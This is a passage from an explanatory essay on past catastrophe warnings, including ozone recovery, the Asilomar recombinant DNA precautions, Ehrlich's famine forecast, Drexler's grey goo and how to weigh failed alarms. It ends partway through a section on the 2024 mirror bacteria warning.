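By November 2026 the treaty's members had phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat, which administers it. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO) and the UN Environment Programme assess the ozone layer every four years. In their 2022 assessment, they expected ozone to return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere, according to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* (2025). ABC Audio's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026) puts the recovery of the Antarctic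 hole in the 2070s. The full 2026 assessment is due at the end of the year, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

This trend is hard to judge from a single year. WMO (2026) ranked the 2025 ozone hole among the five weakest since 1992, but the 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring. NOAA (2026) attributes its size to an unusually strong polar vortex. Paul Newman, who led the 2009 study, estimated that the 2026 hole would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if levels of the chemicals were still at their peak from the year 2000.

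Part of the remaining problem comes from another poorly checked assumption. The Protocol does not restrict ozone-depleting substances that factories use up in making other chemicals, because its negotiators believed that only about 0.5% would escape. Continuing industrial emissions are now slowing the ozone layer's recovery, according to Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer*.

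## Recombinant DNA and the Asilomar precautions

In July 1974, eleven American biologists asked scientists worldwide to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA. Nobody had been harmed, and the biologists admitted they had little data on the danger. Researchers paused the experiments, agreed on safety rules the following year, and then tested for the danger in the laboratory. They found little sign of it and gradually dropped most of the rules. Biologists still disagree about whether the precautions were a mistake.

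### A tumour virus in a gut bacterium

Recombinant DNA is made by joining DNA from different sources. Certain enzymes cut DNA wherever a particular short sequence occurs, and some of them leave ends that stick to any other DNA cut the same way. A biologist can use one of these enzymes to open a plasmid, a small ring of DNA found in bacteria, and then insert a gene from a virus or an animal. Once the plasmid is back inside a bacterium, it copies itself along with the new gene, and the bacterium can soon multiply into billions that carry the gene.

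In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was preparing to join bacterial genes to the DNA of SV40, a monkey virus. His laboratory also considered putting the hybrid into *E. coli*, the bacterium most geneticists used. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, called Berg to object. SV40 causes tumours in hamsters and makes human cells in a dish look like tumour cells, and *E. coli* lives in the human gut. Some of Berg's colleagues feared what Time's *DOOMSDAY* called a "slow-ticking cancer time bomb".

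Some evidence from people already existed, because SV40 had contaminated early polio vaccine, which manufacturers grew in monkey cells. According to Fredrickson's *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991), experts who met in January 1973 knew of no change in cancer rates among several million people who had received the vaccine. Like the cosmic rays that strike the Moon, this was a natural experiment that did not exactly match the risk in question. It was reassuring about a dose of the virus, but none of those people had carried gut bacteria that kept copying its genes.

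Berg put off the *E. coli* step in the autumn of 1971. Within two years a new enzyme had made such work much easier. In June 1973 Herbert Boyer, of the University of California, San Francisco, told a conference that the enzyme could splice DNA from different sources, and someone in the audience said, "Now we can combine any DNA." The participants wrote to the National Academy of Sciences about the hazards, and the Academy asked Berg to lead a committee.

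### The 1974 pause

In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, a letter to *Science*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974) asked for a voluntary halt to two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. *E. coli* exchanges genes with other bacteria, some of which cause disease, so the new DNA might spread widely with unpredictable effects. Berg and colleagues also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main funder of American medical research, to have the hazards tested and to draw up guidelines.

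The letter described the risk as "potential rather than demonstrated". Like Molina and Rowland, it based its prediction on a mechanism, but the prediction was vaguer than theirs. Still, the fear about tumour viruses depended on a series of steps. The altered bacteria would have to escape and either settle in someone's gut or pass their plasmids to bacteria already there. The viral DNA would then have to get out of the bacteria, enter human cells and make them cancerous. For an epidemic, the bacteria would also have to spread from person to person. Researchers could test several of these steps separately, without letting anything escape.

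Many scientists protested, but according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, everyone observed the pause.

### Matching containment to risk

About 150 people met at the Asilomar conference centre in California from 24 to 27 February 1975 to decide whether to end the moratorium on some recombinant DNA experiments. Most were molecular biologists, and many had little training in handling dangerous microbes. Ephraim Anderson, a British bacteriologist who had dealt with epidemics of gut infections, asked members of one panel to raise their hands if they had experience with organisms that cause epidemics, and they admitted that they had too little.

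James Watson, who co-discovered the structure of DNA, had signed the 1974 letter but now called for ending the moratorium without the detailed restrictions that the panel proposed. Maxine Singer, one of the organisers, asked him what had changed in six months. On the third evening a law professor, Roger Dworkin, described how the courts might treat a scientist whose organisms hurt somebody, which made the audience keener to agree on rules. The next day nearly everyone voted for the organisers' statement. Four or five people opposed it, including Watson, Stanley Cohen and the geneticist Joshua Lederberg. Cohen, Boyer's partner in the plasmid experiments, objected to approving wording he had not seen.

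In *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, the organisers, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975), concluded that most of the work could resume, on the principle that containment should match the estimated risk as closely as possible. They described four levels of containment.

| Estimated risk | Main safeguards | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Lab coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature |
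| Low | Also no pipetting by mouth, restricted access, cabinets for work that makes sprays | Joining DNA from bacteria that do not normally exchange genes |
| Moderate | Also gloves, air pressure that keeps microbes in, and weakened bacteria | Putting animal virus DNA into bacteria |
| High | Also air locks, showers, treated air and waste, and rigorously tested weakened bacteria | Some work with genes that make bacteria more dangerous |

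Researchers were to defer a few experiments, such as copying DNA from highly dangerous microbes or genes for toxins. The experiment that had worried Pollack fell under "moderate" instead. Work with mammal DNA required stricter precautions than work with frog DNA, because mammal DNA was more likely to contain hidden viruses that could infect people.

The report says the first estimates of risk would be "difficult and intuitive", so it recommends strict standards at first, with regular reviews that could move an experiment up or down a level.

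The weakened bacteria were the newest part of the plan. Sydney Brenner, a biologist from Cambridge, urged his colleagues to design strains that could not survive outside the laboratory, so that an escape would not matter. The organisers expected this to make experiments safer "by many orders of magnitude". But Grace (2015), who also examined Szilard's record, reports in *The Asilomar Conference* that the weakened *E. coli* later proved hardier than its designers had believed. If the danger had been real, the strains would have given less protection than estimated.

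The day after the conference, an NIH committee adopted the statement as interim rules. Full guidelines followed in June 1976. They banned some experiments and set physical and biological safeguards for the rest according to estimated risk. They were not law, but the NIH required anyone it funded to follow them, and companies did so voluntarily.

### Testing the fear in stages

According to Fredrickson, who directed the NIH when it issued the guidelines, biologists at Asilomar could only learn whether the hazards were real through experiments, some of which were under restriction. The solution was to start with the parts of the process that were safe to study and do the riskier experiments under strong containment.

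The first question was whether K-12, the usual laboratory strain of *E. coli*, could live in people or pass on its plasmids. K-12 came from a patient in the 1920s and had been grown in laboratories ever since. At Asilomar, Anderson and a colleague, William Smith, had presented experiments suggesting that it was unlikely to pass plasmids to other gut bacteria. In 1977 specialists met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, and concluded that there was no serious risk of K-12 turning into a dangerous gut microbe.

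Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin, virologists at the NIH, led a group that studied what would happen if viral DNA did reach an animal inside bacteria. The group used polyoma, a mouse virus that also causes tumours in hamsters. Mice catch polyoma easily, so they would be a sensitive test of whether bacteria could deliver the virus.

The group first measured how infectious the viral DNA was without bacteria. Israel, Chan and colleagues (1979), in *Biological activity of polyoma viral DNA in mice and hamsters*, found that injected DNA was 10,000 to 100,000 times less efficient at infecting mice than complete virus particles. An infective injected dose was between 0.0001 and 0.001 micrograms, which, given the size of the polyoma genome, is roughly 20 million to 200 million copies. Mice that swallowed micrograms of the DNA, at least a thousand times the infective injected dose, did not become infected.

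The main experiments, which the group published in *Science* the same year, used bacteria. Working in a maximum-containment laboratory, they inserted polyoma DNA into plasmids, put the plasmids into weakened *E. coli*, and fed the living bacteria to mice or injected mice with them. The mice did not become infected. The group also put the DNA into a virus that infects bacteria. Injections of this material infected some mice when it carried two copies of the polyoma DNA end to end, an arrangement from which a cell can reconstruct a complete viral genome. Even then, it was far less infectious than polyoma itself.

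If gut bacteria could readily deliver a tumour virus, some of the mice that swallowed the bacteria should have become infected. The result was therefore good evidence against that route, much better than the absence of accidents in laboratories that were taking precautions.

A negative infection test was weaker evidence about cancer. A biologist has to cut the ring of viral DNA to insert it into a plasmid, and a cut in the wrong place stops the virus from multiplying. The infection test is then negative, but the damaged DNA may still cause tumours. *Interrupting the early region of polyoma virus DNA enhances tumorigenicity* (1979) reports that, in newborn hamsters, DNA cut within the gene for one viral protein, the large T antigen, caused markedly more tumours than intact DNA. The hamsters had received the DNA directly, so the finding did not show that bacteria could deliver it. But it meant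 that a negative infection test did not settle whether there was a risk of cancer.

Other objections concerned risks that no mouse experiment could test. In *Dealing With Experts*, the activist group Science for the People doubted that molecular biologists, or anyone else, knew enough to guess at the wider ecological and evolutionary threats. The polyoma tests involved one virus, a weakened host and a few ways into the body. They did not examine bacteria with new resistance to antibiotics, the other main fear in the 1974 letter.

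### Relaxing the rules

By October 1977, one of the biologists who had called for the pause was writing to oppose a bill to regulate the research. Evidence from experts on infectious disease had changed his view of the risk, and he thought a law would now do more harm than good. Over the next year or so, the number of published recombinant DNA studies passed 250, with no sign of harm.

The NIH first substantially loosened its guidelines in December 1978, shortly before the main polyoma papers appeared, and then revised them about every three months. In 1981 Congress's Office of Technology Assessment concluded that early fears that researchers would accidentally create dangerous microbes and lose control of them had been largely unfounded. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Promise and challenge of genetics*, the office added that the techniques were still not "totally without risk".

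The formal pause lasted about seven months and covered only some experiments, but the strict rules remained for nearly four years. Biologists who wanted to copy random pieces of animal DNA had to compete for the few laboratories with enough containment, and universities had to pay for new ones. Grace says the moratorium slowed promising research but gives no figure for the loss. Delay can also hurt people by postponing a useful drug, and that harm is hard to count. Research still continued, and by the late 1970s biologists had isolated or synthesised the genes for insulin and human growth hormone.

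The precautions also had some benefits that did not depend on the danger being real. Before Asilomar, many molecular biologists handled viruses on open benches and drew up cultures by mouth through cotton-plugged pipettes. Grace found that the rules improved general laboratory safety, and Berg later counted this improvement among the conference's most important results.

### Was the precaution a mistake?

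The absence of harm is a poor test of whether the precautions made sense. If biologists had good reason to think there was a 1% chance of spreading cancer through gut bacteria, precautions would be unnecessary 99 times out of 100 but might still be worth taking. Grace points out that the scientists who urged caution did not necessarily think disaster was likely. She adds that people who thought disaster even less likely made better forecasts, but only slightly better if the cautious scientists were also fairly confident of safety.

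The precautions don't explain the good outcome either, because researchers relaxed them and the harm still did not appear. Grace also doubts that they would have been enough against a serious danger. She imagines organisms that escape about once a month and rules that halve the chance of an outbreak. If the organisms cause a brief stomach ache, the rules halve the harm, but if they could destroy civilisation, the rules delay the disaster by only a month.

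Some scientists thought they could have seen in 1975 that the fear was exaggerated. The bacteriologist Bernard Davis argued that natural selection would work against the new bacteria because their extra genes would do them no good. *Darwin, Pasteur and the Andromeda Strain*, a 1977 article in The Harvard Crimson, adds that only a tiny fraction of bacterial species can cause disease, and that those differ in how many cells it takes to infect someone, where in the body they live and how ill they make people. One inserted gene would be unlikely to give a harmless species everything it needs to cause disease. These were good reasons to doubt that altered gut bacteria would cause an epidemic. They applied less well to genes for antibiotic resistance, which help bacteria survive wherever people use the drug, and they did not rule out harm to a laboratory worker who swallowed a large dose of the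 bacteria.

Watson changed his mind within months of signing the letter and, Grace reports, firmly rejected the concern. According to Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* (2025), Berg did not want to answer when asked whether he regretted raising the alarm.

Fredrickson proposes that we judge the conference only by what its participants could have known in February 1975, ignoring the later absence of accidents and the medicines and discoveries that came from the research. Grace tries to apply a similar standard but cannot reach a firm answer. She finds no strong evidence that the world had been close to danger, and no strong argument for safety that the scientists plainly should have noticed. Since most of them thought the concern worth acting on, she tentatively supposes they were right.

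When we judge people by the evidence of their time, we should include evidence they could have obtained by asking. Fredrickson says that one panel's report at Asilomar already contained calculations of how unlikely K-12 was to become dangerous, but the debate moved too fast for people to take them in. Participants at the Falmouth meeting reached their conclusion two years later by similar reasoning. That conclusion might have come sooner if more infectious disease specialists had been at Asilomar. The seven-month pause was easy to justify when the technique was new and nobody had worked through the risks, but the full restrictions were harder to justify by the end of 1978, because the strongest reassurance about K-12 was already more than a year old.

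The main argument for the precautions is that people could reverse them but could not recall a microbe that had spread. This argument held up fairly well, because the NIH could rewrite its guidelines much faster than Congress could have amended a law. But reversing the precautions required new evidence and officials willing to act on it while the public was still worried.

### What the meeting left out

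The organisers kept biological weapons and the genetic engineering of humans off the agenda, although one working group still recommended a treaty against military use. Berg and David Baltimore, another organiser, told Grace that the conference succeeded because it kept to scientific questions. The historian Sheldon Krimsky criticised it for that restriction. He also objected that participants considered the experiments they wanted to do themselves and neglected commercial uses. The public had broader worries from the start. *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks*, a history of the debate in Germany and America, quotes a 1975 *New York Times* article that connected the research with altering human beings to create "armies of obedient slaves".

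The choice of participants also affected what counted as a risk. Nearly all the voters were scientists with a stake in the research, and many wanted to keep outsiders from regulating it. Pollack told Grace that he would probably have explained away his concerns if they had threatened his own work. Members of Science for the People asked in an open letter to the conference that the pause continue until the public had a say, but the conference did not formally discuss the letter.

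Fifty years later, *Taking responsibility* argued that this kind of self-regulation protected scientists' independence in the short run but eventually made the public distrust them. The lawyer Alexander Capron, who spoke at the original meeting, remembered the lawyers' warning differently. He told Michigan Public (2025) that they had warned the scientists that less well-informed people would step in if the scientists did not take the lead.

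An anniversary conference at Asilomar in February 2025 discussed some of the subjects that the 1975 meeting had avoided. The campaign group Biosafety Now reported wide agreement there on limits for research into biological weapons and mirror bacteria, though people on both sides of the mirror bacteria dispute cite the 1975 meeting to support their position. Bossu (2025) notes in *The Asilomar 2025 conference, a pipe dream* that the 2025 conference, unlike the 1975 meeting, did not produce a joint statement.

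## Two predicted catastrophes that did not come: mass famine and self-replicating nanomachines

In 1968 the biologist Paul Ehrlich warned that hundreds of millions of people were about to starve. In 1986 the engineer Eric Drexler warned that tiny self-copying machines might one day consume all life on Earth. Neither disaster has happened, and people who doubt a new warning often mention one or both. Ehrlich gave dates and numbers, so anyone could check his forecast within about twenty years. Drexler explained how a disaster could happen but not when, and nobody has yet built the machine he described.

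### Ehrlich's forecast

Ehrlich opened *The Population Bomb* (1968) with "The battle to feed all of humanity is over." According to Cambridge Blog (2017), he first expected mass starvation in the 1970s and changed the date in later editions. In his 1971 revision, he named both the 1970s and the 1980s. He wrote that the starvation would happen "in spite of any crash programs" and that it was too late to prevent a substantial rise in the world's death rate. He expected at least ten million people, most of them children, to starve each year in the 1970s.

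Ehrlich reached this forecast by extending two trends. The world's population was growing by 2% a year, a rate that would double it in 35 years. Medicine and insecticides had cut death rates in poor countries, while birth rates there stayed high. More than 40% of the people in those countries were under 15 and would soon have children. He saw no sign that they would choose smaller families, as people in rich countries had.

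Food production in poor countries kept up with population until about 1958 and then fell behind. In 1966, after bad harvests, the world had 70 million more people to feed than the year before, but no more food. The United States sent a quarter of its wheat crop to India that year, and Ehrlich did not think it could continue.

The famine forecast depended on the gap between population growth and food growth, so a modest error in either rate could reverse it. If population grows by 2% a year and food by 1%, each person has 18% less food after twenty years. If food grows by 3% instead, each person has about 21% more.

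### Harvests and deaths

Ehrlich was nearly right about population but wrong about food. Growth of 2% a year from 3.5 billion people in 1968 would have given 5.2 billion in 1988, and the actual figure was about 5.1 billion.

Plant breeders, most famously Norman Borlaug in Mexico, had developed short-stemmed wheat that could take heavy doses of fertiliser without falling over. India's wheat harvest rose from about 12 million tonnes in 1965 to about 20 million in 1970. Worldwide, average crop yields have tripled in the last six decades, according to the statistics site Our World in Data (2025).

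People still died in famines, including those in Bangladesh, Cambodia and Ethiopia, but estimates for the two decades add up to several million deaths rather than hundreds of millions. War and government policy caused much of this hunger. Ehrlich could fairly say that these totals are too low, because starving people usually die of a disease they would otherwise have survived. But he had also predicted a rise in the overall death rate, which counts deaths from every cause. That rate fell from about 13 per thousand people a year in the late 1960s to between 9 and 10 by 1990.

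Ehrlich knew about the new crops, but wrote in the 1971 revision that they could at best buy a decade or two in which to stop population growth. Borlaug was only a little more hopeful, saying in his 1970 Nobel lecture that the crops could feed people for about three decades. Ehrlich treated them as a one-time gain that population growth would soon use up. He didn't account for how farmers, breeders and governments would keep responding to scarcity by investing in seed, fertiliser and irrigation. Couples also began to have fewer children, and the world's population growth rate peaked at about the time his book appeared.

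Sometimes a predicted harm fails to appear because people act on the warning, as governments did with CFCs. Ehrlich could not use that defence, because he had said no emergency programme could prevent the deaths. Borlaug had also begun his work in Mexico in the 1940s, long before Ehrlich's book.

The alarm about population also did harm. Ehrlich wanted population control "by compulsion if voluntary methods fail", and many officials and aid donors of the time held similar views. In 1976 and 1977 the Indian government sterilised about eight million people, many of them under pressure. The government had promoted birth control since the 1950s, so Ehrlich's book was at most a small part of the reason for the sterilisations.

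### The bet with Julian Simon

The economist Julian Simon thought forecasts like Ehrlich's ignored what people do when something becomes scarce. According to HumanProgress' *Luck or insight*, he expected a higher price to make people use less of a material, look for new supplies, find substitutes and recycle, until the material became cheaper than before. In 1980 he challenged Ehrlich to choose any raw materials and any period longer than a year.

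Ehrlich and two colleagues chose chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten, and a ten-year period. According to the environmental scientist Donella Meadows, they worked out how much of each metal $200 would buy in 1980. If the same quantities cost more in 1990, after inflation, Simon would pay the difference, and if they cost less, Ehrlich's side would pay. All five metals became cheaper, and in October 1990 Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07.

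Simon was lucky in the decade the bet covered. In *Luck or skill?*, Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2010) worked out who would have won in each of the 99 ten-year periods between 1900 and 2008. Ehrlich would have won 61.6% of them, and the real bet fell in one of the 15 worst periods for him. HumanProgress, a site that favours Simon's view, extended the comparison to 2019 and measured how many hours of work it took to buy the metals instead of their price in dollars. By that measure Simon wins 54.2% of the time. However, a metal can become scarcer and still take fewer hours of work to buy, if wages rise faster than its price.

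Both percentages are less reliable than they look, because 109 years of prices contain only about ten separate decades. Ten-year periods that start a year apart share nine years. The longer trend is more informative. Hannah Ritchie of Our World in Data finds that each man would have won about half the time, but she considers the record since 1900 closer to Simon's view. Econlib's *A longer term Simon Ehrlich bet* quotes her conclusion that the five prices are not much different from those in 1900, although the world's population is about five times as large.

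The bet on metal prices did not test the famine forecast, because those prices depend on booms, wars and cartels and are a poor guide to whether people can eat. Ehrlich thought renewable resources mattered more but accepted Simon's terms. By 1980, the first of the two decades in his forecast had passed without the deaths he had predicted, which was much stronger evidence against him than the price of tin.

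### Drexler's replicators

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), Drexler proposed molecule-sized machines called assemblers, which would build objects one atom at a time. A single assembler would be too slow to make anything large enough to see. At the million atoms a second that Drexler assumed, it would need about 19 billion years to build 12 grams of diamond. It would have to build copies of itself first, so his proposal included self-replication from the start.

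Drexler supposed that a replicator might contain about a billion atoms and copy itself in 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes. The number of replicators after t seconds would then be

2^(t / 1,000)

If the atoms are mostly carbon, one replicator has a mass of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁷ kilograms, and the total grows as follows.

| Time | Doublings | Total mass |
|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | 36 | about a milligram |
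| 18 hours | 66 | more than a tonne |
| 38 hours | 138 | more than the Earth |

Drexler knew that the replicators would run out of raw material long before the last row. But plants and animals contain carbon and other useful elements, and he feared that a replicator able to feed on them could "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". This became known as the "grey goo" problem. Doubling would also leave little time for a warning. In the example, the first tonne appears only eight hours after the first visible speck.

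Drexler did not think this was bound to happen. He proposed developing assemblers in sealed laboratories and designing replicators that could not survive outside them, much as biologists had planned to do with weakened bacteria. He also worried that governments might use the technology deliberately.

The doubling example leaves out heat. In 2000 the nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas calculated that replicators would give off a lot of heat as they took living matter apart and rebuilt it. If they worked slowly enough to warm the planet by only about 4°C, they would need about 20 months to consume all life. Faster ones would give off heat more quickly and be easier to detect. The heat is therefore a possible precursor, but it could appear only after somebody had released the machines.

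### From Joy to the Royal Society

The idea reached a much larger audience in April 2000, when Bill Joy, the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, published *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* in *Wired* magazine. He argued that nuclear weapons require rare materials and large facilities, whereas genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics might one day let a small group cause as much harm with little more than knowledge. Unlike bombs, the products of these technologies could also copy themselves. He wanted researchers to give up the most dangerous lines of work. Unlike Drexler, he gave a rough date, writing that the breakthrough to assemblers seemed quite likely within twenty years, but it had not come by 2020.

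Richard Smalley, who had won a Nobel Prize for discovering a new form of carbon, thought assemblers were impossible. He and Drexler argued about it in *Chemical & Engineering News* in December 2003. Smalley had earlier objected that an assembler would need many tiny "fingers" to control all the atoms taking part in a reaction. He said there would be no room for that many, and that atoms would stick to them. Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers, and that enzymes in living cells build molecules without them.

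Smalley answered that enzymes work in water and cannot make materials such as steel or silicon. Drexler said his machines would instead position reactive molecules precisely. Smalley thought pushing two molecules together would rarely make them react as intended. He accused Drexler of scaring children and promised there would be "no such monster" as a self-replicating mechanical nanobot.

Neither man had an experiment that could settle the question. Bacteria show that self-copying machinery of roughly this size is possible, and some divide every 20 minutes, almost as fast as Drexler's replicators. They have multiplied for billions of years without destroying the biosphere, because they run out of food and other organisms eat them. This is reassuring about replicators that resemble bacteria, but Drexler worried about ones made of tougher materials, which no organism had evolved to eat.

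The British government had asked the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering to study nanotechnology, and in July 2004 they reported that they had seen no evidence that anyone would develop self-replicating nanomachines in the foreseeable future. They were more concerned about manufactured particles and carbon nanotubes that people might inhale, and recommended keeping these materials out of the environment as far as possible until scientists knew more. The materials already existed, so toxicologists could test them.

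That summer Drexler revised the idea himself. In *Safe exponential manufacturing* (2004), Chris Phoenix and Drexler argued that molecular manufacturing did not need free-moving replicators. A desktop factory could contain many tiny tools fixed in place, and could make the parts for a second factory if somebody supplied the materials and instructions. Like a lathe, it could not escape and feed on plants. Building a runaway replicator would be difficult and would have to be done deliberately, and Phoenix and Drexler thought governments should prohibit it. They considered new weapons a more serious danger. Drexler told *Nature* that he wished he had never used the term "grey goo".

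Drexler had a motive for the revision, because grey goo was damaging his whole field's reputation, but his argument doesn't depend on that motive. It removed the main reason to expect an accident, which was that engineers would have to build free-moving replicators to make anything useful. Nobody has shown that such replicators are physically impossible. In 2006 a committee of America's National Research Council concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict what manufacturing systems of this kind would be able to do.

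The claim therefore came to seem less urgent, though nobody had refuted it. Researchers had tested recombinant DNA by feeding the altered bacteria to mice, but nobody could test an assembler because none existed. Forty years without grey goo are evidence that assemblers are hard to build, or that few people have seriously tried, but they are almost no evidence about what assemblers would do.

### "Past alarms failed, so this one will"

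Some people conclude from cases like these that a new warning is probably false too, but that conclusion depends on which past alarms they include in the reference class. They would find that warnings are usually wrong if they listed Ehrlich's famines, grey goo and recombinant DNA, and usually right if they listed CFCs and the nuclear chain reaction.

In a review for the European Environment Agency, Hansen and Tickner tried to check 88 alleged false alarms case by case, and found only four that were false alarms. They looked first at reviews by international scientific bodies, then at national ones, and read individual studies only where neither existed. Their table of cases gives these totals:

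| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain |
| Evidence still unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Alarm that led to no regulation | 11 | Coffee and pancreatic cancer |
| Critics had considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk could increase another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

One of the alleged false alarms was the destruction of the ozone layer, so critics of regulation put some real dangers on their lists. But Hansen and Tickner's review used uneven standards. To call an alarm false, they required "high confidence" of safety, meaning at least 67%, but to call a risk real, they required only a hazard and some exposure, however small. They counted acid rain as real because it had damaged some sensitive mountain forests, although most American forests were not known to have suffered. Evidence that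 a danger was above zero does not refute a critic who says that people exaggerated it.

Hansen and Tickner acknowledge that other researchers might sort the cases differently, and published the full list so that others could try. Their publisher had a position to defend, however. According to PreventionWeb, the volume recommends wider use of the precautionary principle. Another of its chapters, the European Environment Agency's *More or less precaution?*, attributes opposition to the principle partly to "vested interests". This is a reason to check the classifications, but it doesn't make them wrong. Several of the writers who had compiled the alleged false alarms also had a position to defend, because they were campaigning against regulation.

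### Doses, dates and excuses

Even an accurate count would not settle how to judge someone who has raised the same alarm several times. In a 2024 essay, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander argued that failed early warnings are weak evidence about a hazard that grows. In one of his examples, a patient takes increasing doses of an experimental drug against a doctor's advice. The patient takes the doctor's warnings less seriously after each harmless dose, until one dose is fatal. Alexander was partly answering people who dismiss warnings about AI because earlier systems did no harm.

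We can put numbers on the example. Suppose there will be ten increasing doses, and the doctor is 90% sure that one of them is the first harmful one but has no idea which. The chance that the first dose is harmful is then 9%. After k harmless doses, Bayes' rule gives

P(harm at some later dose) = 0.09 × (10 − k) / (0.09 × (10 − k) + 0.10)

A second doctor, who starts with only a 20% probability that any of the ten is harmful, can use the same method.

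| Harmless doses so far | First doctor: harm at some later dose | First doctor: harm at the next dose | Second doctor: harm at some later dose | Second doctor: harm at the next dose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 9% | 20% | 2% |
| 5 | 82% | 16% | 11% | 2.2% |
| 9 | 47% | 47% | 2.4% | 2.4% |

After five harmless doses, the first doctor should be only slightly less sure that the drug is dangerous, and more worried about the next dose than about the first. Alexander is right that a patient who counts this as five failed predictions has misunderstood the warning. But the doctor's overall confidence should still fall with each harmless dose, reaching zero after the tenth.

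The weakness of Alexander's reply is that it can excuse any forecaster. After the tenth dose, the doctor could say that the eleventh will be harmful, and could repeat the prediction after every later dose. Another of his examples, the death of the elderly Fidel Castro, avoids this problem because everyone agrees that people die and actuarial tables show roughly when. With a new technology, people often disagree about whether any dangerous level exists, so a forecaster who uses this argument should say in advance where the range ends.

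It also matters how confident people were when they gave each warning. If a doctor says that the next dose carries a 9% risk of harm and it does none, there is nothing to explain. But suppose the doctor was 90% sure that one dose would cause harm, then 90% sure about the next, and neither did. Two such errors in a row should happen only once in a hundred times.

Alexander's reply doesn't work as a defense of Ehrlich, who was almost certain of mass starvation and named the decades in which it would occur. People had good reason to trust his later forecasts less, especially when he sounded equally sure. Forecasters deserve more patience if they gave a low probability, stated a condition that nobody has met, or explained what was wrong with their original reasoning, as Drexler did in 2004. Ehrlich only moved his predicted dates later.

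When many forecasters fail in the same way, the fault is more likely to lie in their method than in any one of them. The brothers William and Paul Paddock predicted mass famine in *Famine 1975!* (1967), and *The New Republic* had announced in 1965 that the famine had already started. They too extended the trends in food and population and expected too little from farmers and plant breeders. The same doubt applies to any forecast that assumes people will not change their behaviour as a shortage grows. It applies less to the warning about CFCs, because chlorine would destroy ozone whatever happened to prices.

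A failed forecast is evidence against the hazard itself only if the harm would probably have appeared by now had the hazard been real. The American swine flu programme of 1976, one of Hansen and Tickner's four false alarms, illustrates this. Health officials feared a repeat of the 1918 pandemic after twelve soldiers at a New Jersey base fell ill and one died. One popular theory held that virulent strains returned every sixty or seventy years, and every previous new strain had caused a major epidemic.

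The government vaccinated 40 million people, and the epidemic never came. Officials stopped the programme that December, after reports that the vaccine was causing a rare nerve disease. One adviser had suggested storing the vaccine until the virus spread, but the committee never properly discussed this. The failed prediction was good evidence against the theories about cycles and against officials who had presented their advice as unanimous. It was very weak evidence about whether flu from pigs could cause a pandemic, because nobody had a sound reason to expect one in that particular winter. In 2009 a different swine flu virus spread around the world and, by American government estimates, killed between 150,000 and 575,000 people in its first year.

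## Mirror bacteria: a warning about organisms that do not yet exist

In December 2024, 38 scientists asked their colleagues not to create mirror bacteria, hypothetical microbes built from mirror images of the molecules in all known life. They feared that these microbes could infect people, animals and plants whose immune systems would fail to recognise them. Biologists who worried about recombinant DNA in the 1970s could test their fears by feeding altered bacteria to mice. A similar test of mirror bacteria would require someone to create the organism that the 38 scientists want to prevent.

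### Left-handed and right-handed molecules

Your left and right hands have the same parts in the same order, but a left glove doesn't fit a right hand. Many molecules also exist in two mirror-image forms, and chemists call such molecules chiral, from the Greek word for hand. Living things mostly use only one form of each, building proteins from left-handed amino acids and DNA from right-handed units.

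The two forms behave alike except when they interact with other chiral molecules. For example, mirror-image glucose tastes as sweet as ordinary glucose but provides no calories because our enzymes cannot process it (Zhu, 2025).

A mirror bacterium would be made with the mirror image of every chiral molecule in an ordinary bacterium. Its parts would fit one another just as an ordinary bacterium's do, so with suitable food it should live equally well. But its parts would not fit the molecules that other organisms use to detect, attack or digest bacteria. Evolution could not have produced such a cell from ordinary life, because it works in small steps and cannot reverse all of an organism's molecules at once. The fact that mirror bacteria have never caused harm is therefore no evidence that they would be safe.

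### From the laboratory to the wild

Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024) set out the warning in a *Science* paper, *Confronting risks of mirror life*, and published a 299-page technical report with it. Their argument has several steps, and the evidence is much better for some than for others.

Somebody would first have to build a mirror bacterium. Chemists can already make mirror versions of some large proteins and stretches of DNA, but a whole bacterium would be far more complex than anything biologists have engineered. Adamala and colleagues thought it was probably at least a decade away. Two of them later estimated 10 to 30 years in Think Global Health, and The Scientist's *Mirror Microbes Could End All Life on Earth* reports an estimated cost of about half a billion dollars. Experiments with mirror molecules support these forecasts only loosely.

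Immune cells detect a bacterium when its molecules fit their receptors, and nearly all of these molecules are chiral. In experiments, mirror proteins resist being cut into the fragments that immune cells display to one another, and they do not reliably trigger antibodies. The authors infer that a whole mirror bacterium would escape many defences. Ordinary bacteria regularly enter the body through small breaks in the skin and gut, and the immune system clears them. If it failed to clear mirror bacteria, they might multiply until they killed their host.

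Adamala and colleagues call this escape "likely" and say that the infection "may be lethal". The American Association of Immunologists (AAI, 2025) reports that they were unsure whether the cells that swallow bacteria could still engulf and kill mirror ones. Some other defences depend less on handedness. *Microbial Primer*, a 2026 review, says that these might keep working, but that it is unclear what would switch them on if the body had not noticed an infection.

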